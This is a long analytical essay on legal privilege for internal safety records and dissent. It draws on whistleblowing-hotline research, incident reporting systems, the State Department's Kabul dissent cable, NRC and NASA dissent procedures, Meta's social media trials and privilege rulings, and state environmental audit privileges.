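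NAVEX gave two accounting professors, Stubben and Welch, limited access to nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. The records ran from 2004 to 2017, according to Security Magazine. Stubben and Welch compared the number of reports at each company with its later government fines and major lawsuits, using regressions to adjust for other differences between companies. Companies with more reports had fewer fines and lawsuits, and paid less.

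The researchers summarised an earlier version of the study, covering just over 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). That version compared companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one whose use exceeded that of five-sixths of the others. The company with heavier use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%.

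Stubben and Welch explain their result by arguing that reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues. They point out that a badly run company should have both more to report and more lawsuits, which would push the figures in the opposite direction. But good management could produce the same result even if the hotline had no effect. Attentive managers may encourage employees to speak up and also treat customers and staff better, so their companies would attract fewer lawsuits. This alternative is plausible because the earlier version found that companies that used their hotlines heavily tended to be more profitable, and that those with weaker corporate governance tended to use them less.

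A laboratory experiment can avoid this problem by assigning people to different rules. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested reporting systems in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, which it describes as the usual situation in practice. It concluded that such systems may do harm. People in a laboratory have much less at stake than an engineer who could lose a career, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that more reporting is always better.

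Stubben and Welch's result is still useful evidence against the simplest version of the managers' fear, because the companies with the most reports on record did not get sued more. It is weaker evidence about dissent records, because about 55% of the reports concerned human resources matters such as harassment and only 8% concerned workplace safety. The researchers also could not read what employees had written, so they could not check whether a warning like the engineer's had ever hurt a company in court.

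### What nine industries do

The engineer fears her employer, but many incident reports come from companies, which have different reasons to stay silent. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed how American reporting systems handle both individuals and companies in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven features, shown in the table for NASA's aviation system.

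| Design dimension | Options | NASA's system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, other outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Mostly aviation workers, to an agency that doesn't regulate them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety |
| How close the risk came to harm | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss, actual harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
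| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential, then de-identified |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Alerts and published accounts |

Wei and Heim conclude that individuals often need anonymity or confidentiality, because fear of exposure is a main reason they don't report. The longer version of their paper adds that this fear persists even when a system is anonymous. The example of the five suspects suggests that the fear is often reasonable. Wei and Heim also warn that anonymous reports may be less reliable and that investigators may be unable to follow them up. Most systems that legally require companies to report identify the company, at least to the agency that receives the report.

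Mandatory systems, which usually cover serious harm and send reports to a regulator, can produce a lot of information. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in a central Food and Drug Administration database come from device manufacturers that are legally required to submit them. But companies exploit vague rules. After some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, companies did not report such thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

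Voluntary systems can collect the near misses that mandatory ones usually leave out, but they depend on trust. The American railway regulator copied NASA's aviation reporting system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much keener, since they compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run a programme. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues more directly for compulsion, because the early signs of most AI incidents are visible almost only to the developers, who have the least incentive to report them.

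Wei and Heim's study is more a guide to common practice than a test of what works. They chose which systems to examine, classified individual systems from only seven of the nine industries, and did not measure whether anonymity changed the number or quality of reports.

In a 2005 survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were safe from discovery. Congress gave hospitals such a privilege that year, but hospital staff have shown little sign of being more candid since.

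A company can only report incidents it knows about, so mandatory reporting still depends on employees speaking up. Wei and Heim found evidence that employees hold back, even internally, when the law requires their organisation to pass on their names. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring the company to identify itself but leave out the employee's name. European aviation law takes a similar approach, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests it as a model for the incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires.

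## What do government dissent channels show?

Hospitals and airlines built most of their reporting systems to record events such as accidents and near misses. An engineer who thinks a release date is too early has no event to report, so her objection would fit poorly into these systems. Three American agencies have procedures for this kind of disagreement, which differ mainly in who can read the dissent. The State Department keeps it internal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sometimes publishes it, and NASA sends it up the chain of command with the opposing case.

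### The State Department's rules

In 1970 more than 50 diplomats signed a letter against the American invasion of Cambodia that leaked to the press. President Nixon phoned a senior official and demanded that he fire them. The diplomats kept their jobs, and by April 1972 the State Department had created the Dissent Channel, a formal route for disagreeing with foreign policy, according to Berndt and Holzer in *The State Department Dissent Channel*.

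The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) sets out the channel's rules. American citizens employed by the department can use it, but contractors, retirees and foreign staff can't. A message must concern a substantive question of foreign policy that the author could not raise fully, or in time, through normal channels. Complaints about fraud or mismanagement go to the inspector general instead. The author needs nobody's approval, and ambassadors who receive a message must forward it promptly even if they disagree with it.

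The message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house advisers, who immediately give copies to the Secretary, three other top officials and the chair of the Open Forum, an employee group that monitors the channel. The staff must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. If the author works for another agency, the head of that agency also gets a copy. The staff's director may show the message to other senior people in the department, but it goes no further.

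Anyone who retaliates against the author or improperly reveals her message faces discipline, which can include dismissal. No one may count the message against her in a performance review.

The channel is confidential but not anonymous, because the standard format begins with the author's name and post. The officials whose policy she criticises may well know who she is, so within the department she relies on the ban on reprisals for protection.

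### What an agency can withhold

The department's manual binds its staff, but it doesn't allow the department to withhold a message from a court. To do that, the government relies on the deliberative process privilege, which covers advice and opinions that officials write before their agency makes a decision. Facts generally remain open to discovery unless they can't be separated from the advice. The Kentucky hospital got more protection than this when Marietta Jones, the patient who fell, asked for its root cause analysis.

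A litigant can overcome the privilege by showing enough need. The judge considers how relevant the document is, whether other evidence could serve instead, how serious the case is, what part the government played in it, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid. Courts routinely refuse the privilege when they have good reason to think the document would shed light on government misconduct.

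The Freedom of Information Act has a matching exemption for requests from the public. Under the Act, a requester's need for a document doesn't matter. Since 2016, an agency has been able to withhold a document under the exemption only if it foresees harm from releasing it, and it can no longer use this privilege to withhold documents that are at least 25 years old. The Act gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress.

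Under the privilege, a warning that officials rejected stays protected, even though it may be the advice the public most wants to read. Advice can lose its protection if an agency expressly adopts it as the reason for its decision.

### The cable from Kabul

On 13 July 2021, diplomats at the American embassy in Kabul sent a dissent cable to Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State. The Taliban took the city on 15 August. Four days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the diplomats had predicted rapid Taliban gains and the collapse of the Afghan army, and suggested ways to speed up an evacuation. NBC Bay Area's *Diplomats Urged State Dept. to Begin Evacuations From Afghanistan Last Month* (2021) added that about two dozen diplomats had urged the department to begin an airlift. During the evacuation, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and more than 100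 Afghans.

Under the 1998 timetable, a reply on 24 August, nine days after the city fell, would have been at the early end of the normal range. The limits on circulation may have mattered more, because the rule that protected the diplomats also kept their warning from people who could have acted on it. According to The American Prospect, the cable never reached the White House staff coordinating the withdrawal, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, learned about it from the newspaper. Officials later told Congress that sharing it with the White House would have been inappropriate.

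Members of Congress from both parties asked for the cable. In March 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, by then chaired by Republican Michael McCaul, subpoenaed it and the department's reply. The department proposed a briefing instead, according to a letter from McCaul (2023). It then added a summary of about one page of the four-page cable.

Blinken's department argued that releasing the cable would have "a profound chilling effect" on future authors, who would fear that their names or recommendations would not stay confidential. In a second letter, McCaul (2023) criticized both the summary and this argument. He wrote that removing names could not explain the loss of three pages, and that the subject of an investigation should not be allowed to paraphrase the evidence. The official who presented the summary could not or would not tell the committee how many people had signed the cable.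 The press had already reported that there were 23, and a department lawyer eventually confirmed this.

The department had cited a precedent from 1975, when it refused to give Congress a dissent memo on Cyprus by the diplomat Thomas Boyatt. It instead supplied a document that mixed extracts from the memo with other departmental papers. Boyatt later complained that his text had been "cut into pieces" and padded with "drivel" to disguise it. This is a strong reason to distrust summaries, because most of their readers, unlike Boyatt, have not seen the original.

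McCaul also quoted three retired ambassadors who wanted Congress to see the Kabul cable. One of them, James Jeffrey, thought the prospect of outside review would push the department to take dissent seriously, which is the 6D effect applied to a government department. Another, Ryan Crocker, had won an award for dissent and suggested removing the names. But retired ambassadors have little to fear from the department, so their confidence is weak evidence of how a junior officer would feel.

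In May, with a committee vote scheduled on holding Blinken in contempt of Congress, the department relented and let McCaul and the senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, read the cable at its headquarters with some personal information removed, as Hansler, Conte and Forrest reported in *House Foreign Affairs chairman views dissent cable on Afghanistan withdrawal*. In June it agreed to let the rest of the committee see the cable too. McCaul then treated the subpoena as satisfied, according to Courthouse News' *Deal on Afghanistan withdrawal docs brings House GOP to drop Blinken subpoena*.

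The two sides had considered several forms of access.

| Form of access | What lawmakers could do | Risk to the people who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and briefing (the department's offer) | Hear the department's account, without being able to check it | Very small |
| Copy without names or identifying marks (the committee's offer) | Check the summary and quote the cable in public | Details of the argument might identify someone |
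| Private viewing by two members (May) | Check the summary, but leave without a copy | Small |
| Private viewing by the whole committee (June) | The same, with many more readers | Somewhat larger, since more people could leak |

The viewing worked fairly well as a compromise. Lawmakers from both parties could compare the summary with the original, and the department did not have to publish anyone's name. But arranging it took almost two years and a threat of contempt, and the public still had to rely on what the lawmakers chose to tell it.

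Diplomats have continued to use the channel, so the simplest version of the prediction that disclosure would deter them has not held up. *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*, published by The Bulwark, reports that in 2025 hundreds of officials signed a cable to Blinken's successor, Marco Rubio, against the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Some dissenters evidently don't want secrecy. The Foreign Service Journal (2021) reported that two messages about the department's response to the January 2021 attack on the Capitol appeared in the press before anyone had submitted them. But disclosure would be most likely to silence a worried officer writing alone, without hundreds of co-signers, and nobody outside the department can count the cables that such officers decided not to send.

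### Dissent that outsiders can read

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, gives its staff two ways to object. The first lets an employee who works on a document refuse to concur before the agency issues it. She writes her reasons on a form, her supervisor comments, and the official responsible for the document has to respond. The form goes into the record, and she can ask the agency to publish it.

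If the agency has already taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A panel examines the technical argument, and it includes someone from a list she proposes. A senior manager then decides, and she can appeal. If she agrees, the agency can publish the file after the case closes, with sensitive details removed.

Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant's owner had not shown that important equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults, and that the reactors should stay shut until it had. The agency rejected his opinion and then his appeal. By then the Associated Press had obtained the opinion, and the agency released the file in September 2014. The public could then compare his argument with the agency's reasons for rejecting it, which nobody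 outside government can do with the Kabul cable. Requiring a dissenter's consent probably means that confident dissenters are published more often, but it also allows nervous ones to refuse.

NASA's procedure grew out of an engineer's unsent warning about the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Rodney Rocha, an engineer, wanted images of the damage, but managers declined to request them. He wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Rocha told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command, so a privilege against discovery would not have helped him.

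People at NASA can now agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides jointly write a document that lists the facts they agree on and each side's position and reasons. The document goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. NASA also gives its engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from the managers who have to meet the schedule.

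Before a shuttle flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching because foam might again break off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they recorded their objections in the flight's official paperwork. They chose not to appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The disagreement was public before the launch. The shuttle landed safely, though one safe landing is weak evidence of whether the risk was worth taking.

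### Do employees trust these channels?

State Department staff have used their dissent channel sparingly. Berndt and Holzer count 404 retired messages between 1972 and 2017, an average of almost nine a year, with a peak of 33 in 1977. In the early 1980s, when use had fallen to five messages a year, many officers said they were afraid to use the channel. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, the head of the foreign service suggested that the decline might instead be a sign of success. The totals can't show which explanation is right.

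POGO's *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a review of six agencies' channels by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that many federal employees considered the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation, although some users said they had suffered none. It found few public examples of dissent changing a policy. Berndt and Holzer maintain that messages have led the State Department to adjust policies and timetables. Holzer used to run the department's channel and presented the summary of the Kabul cable to Congress, so she knows the files but is not neutral. Confidentiality makes their claim nearly impossible to check. It also weakens POGO's finding, because a cable that quietly changed a policy would stay classified, while one that failed might leak.

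More recent surveys measure general fear of speaking up rather than trust in a particular channel. In a Partnership for Public Service survey, only one in four federal employees believed they could report wrongdoing without retribution (Moynihan, 2026, *Federal government employees are not ok*). The Partnership ran its own survey because the government had cancelled the official one for 2025. The diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), received 1,061 responses to a survey in August and September 2026. Some respondents said that reports from abroad had to match Washington's political views and that bad news went unreported (AFSA, 2026, *Trust is Gone*). In the same survey, 71% worried that someone was monitoring their activities or communications, though the union cautions that this is not proof of monitoring (The Steady State and Cekuta, 2026, *America's Diplomats*).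 The union is fighting the administration over bargaining rights, and unhappy members may have been more likely to respond.

The Dissent Channel still formally exists, and both the State Department's careers page and the rules on its website in May 2026 mention it. But since April 2025 the State Department's *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025) has marked the manual's sections on the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum as "under review". New recruits no longer hear about the channel during orientation, according to New York Times reporting cited in AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported that one winner of a 2025 award for a dissent message from USAID's Mexico office said the Secretary of State had publicly denied the message existed.

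NASA staff have also gone outside their agency's procedure. In July 2025 nearly 300 current and former employees, many of them anonymous, signed an open letter objecting to budget cuts and warning against weakening the separate safety authority created after the Columbia accident. At the NRC, a May 2025 executive order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. The order did not abolish the dissent procedures, but managers who have to meet a deadline are less patient with colleagues who refuse to concur.

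### What a company could copy

Secrecy from outsiders looks like the least necessary protection in these channels. NRC staff file opinions that the public may later read, and diplomats went on signing cables after one had leaked and Congress had seen it. Fear of reprisal comes up far more often, from the officers of the early 1980s to the federal employees surveyed in 2026. A written ban on reprisal doesn't remove that fear, because staff doubt that their leaders will honour it. Protection from reprisal probably matters most in getting someone to write a warning, but whether the warning does any good depends more on who has to answer it. The State Department guarantees a reply from the Secretary's advisers, whereas the NRC brings in a panel to examine the argument. No agency has changed one of these features while holding the others constant, so this ranking is a judgement.

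A carmaker could adopt all of these procedures, but it would face different legal consequences. Federal law generally bars claims for damages over officials' policy choices, so the government mainly risked embarrassment from the Kabul cable. Agencies do sometimes pay settlements. NASA paid the families of Columbia's crew more than $26 million, but the money came from taxpayers and the agency faced no risk of bankruptcy. For the carmaker, the best features of these procedures would also give the cyclist's lawyers their strongest evidence. A NASA-style dissent would put the engineer's and her manager's names under a statement that the brakes respond late in rain. A guaranteed answer would record exactly why the company released the system anyway.

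The deliberative process privilege belongs to the government. Giving companies a similar privilege would remove a more important check than it does at the State Department, because often only an injured person's lawyer can force a carmaker to produce an internal warning. The State Department still has to answer to Congress and an inspector general, and handle requests for its old files.

The private viewing that ended the Kabul dispute is roughly equivalent to a protective order that lets only the lawyers read a document. McCaul wanted to know what the cable said, so he could drop his subpoena once the department agreed to let his whole committee read it. But the cyclist has to prove what the company knew, so his lawyers need to show the email to a jury, not just read it themselves.

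## What would be lost if these records were closed to courts?

If a new privilege covered the engineer's email, the cyclist's lawyers could still examine the car and question the engineer under oath. But they would lose the document that shows when the carmaker learned about the late braking and who released the system anyway. Opponents of the privilege worry about the cyclist, other road users, the public and the engineer herself.

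Without the email, the cyclist might lose his case or settle for much less. The privilege would also help companies that ignored warnings more than those that acted on them. A carmaker that fixed the brakes after a warning could waive the privilege and show the jury the email, while one that ignored the warning would withhold it.

Other road users would lose some protection, since the 6D effect deters companies only if a court can read the warning. A regulator could supply some of that pressure, but it would have to know which of a company's many messages to ask for, whereas an injured person's lawyers have a strong reason to search for everything about one fault. What they find can also reach the public, including people who never sue.

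The engineer would lose her proof that she had found the brake fault. After the crash, the carmaker might claim that she had tested the brakes and missed it. Her email would clear her, but the company would decide whether anyone saw it. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned his managers in July 1985 that a failed seal could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". After Challenger broke up in January 1986, he gave his memos to the presidential commission, so it had more than his word that he had warned them. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting the author use her own report, as Congress did for hospital staff who sue over retaliation.

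These arguments assume that someone wrote the warning down. If fear of lawsuits would have kept the engineer from writing it, a privilege doesn't deprive the cyclist of any evidence. The social media trials of 2026 are a useful example because the companies wrote a great deal down and juries saw it.

### What internal research added to the social media trials

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and other social media companies over harm to young people. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that jurors saw an internal memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing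 apps, even though Instagram's minimum age was 13. Another document included the line that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens".

These documents could not show what had harmed Kaley in particular. The companies pointed to medical records describing abuse at home, and to her therapist, who had never recorded social media as a cause. Jurors had to weigh that evidence against testimony from Kaley and from experts. The documents were more relevant to whether the companies knew of a danger and failed to warn her. That knowledge also bears on punitive damages, which made up half the award: $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026).

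Internal research probably mattered more in New Mexico, where a day earlier a jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state accused Meta of misleading consumers about safety. According to Newsday, the jury considered specific public statements by Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and two other executives. To show that such a statement was misleading, a state usually has to compare it with what the company knew, and much of the evidence for that is inside the company.

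One such piece of evidence was Project MYST, an unpublished survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta ran with the University of Chicago. The state obtained it through discovery. The Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* reports that one in three teenagers described their own use as compulsive, and that parental monitoring was not linked to how well teenagers could control their attention to the platforms. The second finding weakened the suggestion that parents only needed to supervise their children better. But a survey could not prove that Instagram caused the compulsive use, and teenagers with trauma in their lives were more likely to report problems. The psychiatrist who explained the survey to the jury was the state's paid expert.

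Meta's Project Mercury, from 2020, came closer to testing cause and effect. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, researchers studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. Those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to school districts' court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The districts allege that Meta then stopped further work and internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative." Media coverage could have affected the result, because participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better. That possibility is a reason to run a better experiment, but the public couldn't ask for one without knowing about the first.

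The record that most resembles the engineer's email is a chat message in which a Meta researcher allegedly told a colleague, "oh my gosh yall IG is a drug", and added, "We're basically pushers". The Markup's *We're basically pushers* also describes a perhaps more important disclosure. The plaintiffs say that Meta's researchers found "severe" problematic use among 3.1% of Facebook users and "mild" problems among another 55%, but that the company published only the 3.1%. Meta has replied that the lawsuits oversimplify young people's mental health.

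The chat message is weak evidence of addiction, since it is one researcher's excited description of other people's behaviour, but it is better evidence that employees were worried. Plaintiffs' lawyers also choose the most damaging lines from an enormous number of documents, as YouTube's spokesman complained when he called one slide "cherry-picked". The Mercury and MYST research is harder to dismiss as cherry-picked, because jurors can hear about its methods and results. A privilege limited to personal objections would have protected the chat message but not the research, while a self-critical analysis privilege might have protected all three.

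On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its competitors adopt comparable protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). It also promised to cap young users' daily time on its apps and stop push notifications during school hours (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The deal still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

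Nobody can say how much the internal documents contributed to that sum. Meta faced dozens of states at once and had already lost two jury trials, in which jurors heard from former employees and experts as well as reading documents. But while the Los Angeles jury was deliberating, one of Kaley's lawyers told Fortune (2026) that the case was historic whatever the result, and stressed the importance of getting the companies' documents into the public record.

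### Four documents about research on teenagers

The states nearly missed some of this evidence because Meta claimed attorney-client privilege over it. The claim covered four documents in which Meta's researchers discussed what company lawyers had told them to do with research on teenagers. The District of Columbia, which had sued Meta separately in 2023, noticed that the documents might be privileged and alerted the company, which then took them back.

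All four records were created between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced the federal lawsuits. According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the first two relayed advice to remove parts of the research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned slides for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

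Judge Yvonne Williams assumed that the documents were privileged and rejected the argument that Meta had waived privilege. She then applied the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses the privilege if the legal advice furthers a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct. In D.C., the exception covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability during a lawsuit. Probable cause is a fairly low standard, and she stressed in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so.

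Other judges disagreed, or looked at a different question.

| Date | Judge or court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | Williams, D.C. | The exception applies, so Meta must hand over the four documents |
| 5 January 2026 | Williams, D.C. | Refuses to reconsider |
| 12 January 2026 | Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, federal court in California | The exception does not apply |
| 15 January 2026 | Judge Carolyn Kuhl, state court in Los Angeles | The exception does not apply |
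| July 2026 | D.C. Court of Appeals | Refuses to overturn Williams's orders before the case ends |
| 25 August 2026 | Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, federal court in California | Meta must reveal a July 2023 chat because the lawyers' advice was not legal advice |

When Meta asked Williams to reconsider, she refused to let it use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the documents, according to Curley (2026) in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*. Her second reason was that the communications were direct evidence of the consumer fraud the District alleged.

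Kang started from the principle, which Williams would have accepted, that the privilege does not protect a lawyer's advice to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning at length. For the first two documents, the researchers had discussed changing the MYST study proposal but had left the wording alone. Meta had seven versions of the study. The third document concerned a redesign of the same study, and Kang found no instruction in it to destroy or alter evidence. Lawyers' edits to the slides did go through, but Meta had kept the originals. Kang ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions so that the states could compare them, and he left the states free to try again if any of those versions did not exist.

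Kuhl also ruled that lawyers may privately advise a company on the direction of future research and on whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in the lawsuit. But the other side may show jurors the research itself and point out that the company never published it.

The legal standards differed as well. The Ninth Circuit requires the party seeking documents in a civil case to show that the exception probably applies, which is harder than showing probable cause. Kang also considered sworn statements from Meta's employees, which Williams had declined to consider. Employees' statements in their own employer's favour don't prove much, but the surviving drafts are a good answer to the charge that Meta destroyed evidence.

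Drafts are less useful when a lawyer intervenes before the research starts. If the carmaker's lawyer persuades the engineer to drop rain from her tests, there is no earlier result to compare with the final one. Under Kuhl's ruling, the cyclist could tell the jury that nobody had tested the brakes in rain, but might never find out why. Similarly, if a lawyer talks the engineer out of writing a warning, there is no draft of it to find.

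The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, and NetChoice, an association of online businesses, asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders. Their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argued that "obfuscating" liability was too vague a test. Almost any advice about legal risk can make a later lawsuit harder to win. If an engineer only suspects a fault, a lawyer who tells her not to write "this is negligence" may be correcting a mistake rather than hiding a crime. The groups objected even more strongly to Williams's second reason, because plaintiffs often allege fraud, and the allegation alone would threaten the defendant's privilege.

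Their objection to the second reason is convincing, since a document can be evidence of a fraud without having helped anyone commit it. On the first, the Chamber is right that the exception needs a clearer limit than obfuscation. But the brief also describes advice about avoiding damaging documents as routine and essential work for a company lawyer. If so, the privilege conceals advice that makes warnings disappear as well as advice on obeying the law. The Chamber warned that a weaker privilege would lead companies to censor their own communications, but Meta's researchers were complaining that its lawyers were already censoring theirs.

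The D.C. Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition in July. It could intervene at that stage only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion, as quoted in MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The denial therefore doesn't mean the appeals judges would have applied the exception themselves. They may never have to decide, because the August settlement also resolves the District's lawsuit, according to Congress Heights on the Rise's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026).

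### The chat that jurors saw

When Meta tried to keep a former researcher from testifying about its lawyers, Gonzalez Rogers avoided the question of fraud and said that a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice. She made an exception for one exhibit that was entirely legal opinion, as Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports. She added that even where the advice was privileged, a witness could generally describe what a report contained before and after a lawyer changed it.

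Four days later she overruled Kang and let jurors see a chat from 7 July 2023 between members of Instagram's teen well-being team. It appears to be the fourth disputed document, since its date and some of its wording match. The team was preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and lawyers were removing figures that showed teenagers saw eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the rate adults did, according to MLex (2026). One employee guessed that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail", and later passed on a lawyer's instruction to get the slides "buttoned up" so that they created no litigation risk for Mosseri.

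Francesco Fogu, a design director who took part in the chat, testified that the team had moved the deleted material to later slides and that the meeting led to new protections for teenagers. Mosseri said he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. If Fogu is right, the editing may have done little harm. But without the chat, the states could not have questioned Fogu about the editing in front of a jury.

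The chat can also be used to argue for a privilege. Another employee thought the lawyers wanted "to avoid more facebook files", a reference to the internal research that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. If the slides had been protected from discovery, the lawyers would have had less reason to edit them, and Mosseri might have received the figures in their original place. But a privilege would not have stopped another leak.

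Meta settled the day after jurors saw the chat, but a deal with so many states must have taken longer than a day to negotiate, so the timing is weak evidence that the chat prompted the settlement.

The dispute also shows how much work an existing privilege creates. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, Meta dropped privilege claims over more than 73,841 documents months after the deadline for gathering facts. A new privilege for safety records would give companies another reason to withhold documents and put off arguing about them.

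### What happened when states protected environmental audits?

Some American states have protected environmental audits, in which a company checks whether its plants comply with pollution law. Oregon made these audits privileged in 1993, and more than 20 states have since passed laws that give companies a privilege, immunity for violations they report, or both.

Suppose a chemical company's audit finds that a storage tank is leaking. Under a law like Oregon's, neither the state regulator nor a neighbour with a contaminated well can use the audit report in court. They can still test the water, question employees and obtain any records the law requires the company to keep. Oregon also withdraws the privilege if the audit reveals a violation and the company does not promptly try to fix it. This makes Oregon's privilege better designed than the 2005 hospital privilege, which applies whether or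 not the hospital fixes anything. But a neighbour who has not read the report may struggle to prove that the company ignored a problem described in it.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these privileges in its 1995 audit policy. It argued that they would hide evidence of violations from the public, encourage secrecy and cause lawsuits over which documents counted as audits. It also doubted that companies needed them, citing a survey in which more than 90% of companies that audited said one reason was to find and fix violations before inspectors found them. The EPA instead offered a safe harbour, waiving much of the penalty for companies that found a violation, reported it promptly and corrected it. This leaves the documents open to courts. States need the EPA's approval to run federal pollution programmes, which gave the agency some power over them, and Texas narrowed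 its privilege in 1997 after the agency objected.

There is little evidence that the privileges increased auditing. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers and found no significant difference in auditing between states with and without the privileges. This counts against the claim that companies will look for problems only if courts can't read the results. It is weaker evidence about candour, since a survey of how often companies audit doesn't measure what the auditors left out.

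Other research suggests that immunity and inspections do more to encourage reporting. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that plants were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, and if they had immunity for what they reported. Companies, like pilots, seem more willing to report violations when they think they may be caught.

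In a later paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected plants less often after they reported their own violations, and that those plants improved their compliance and environmental performance. This is encouraging, but better-managed plants may have been more willing to report in the first place. But in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico found that companies mostly reported minor violations, such as missing paperwork, while the EPA's own investigations uncovered more serious ones.

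None of these studies isolates the effect of privilege on pollution. A state that passes an audit privilege may also be friendlier to industry in other ways, so a simple comparison of its pollution with another state's would be hard to interpret.

### The regulator reads the reports, but the public can't

The best defence of secrecy comes from the nuclear industry, which kept its reports from the public but shared them with its regulator. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve had stuck similarly at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had recommended clearer instructions for operators, but those instructions never reached Three Mile Island. After the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collects accounts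 of such events from plant staff and circulates the lessons to other plants.

The institute also voluntarily gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on condition that the commission not release them without the institute's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group critical of nuclear power, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission refused, relying on an exemption for confidential commercial information.

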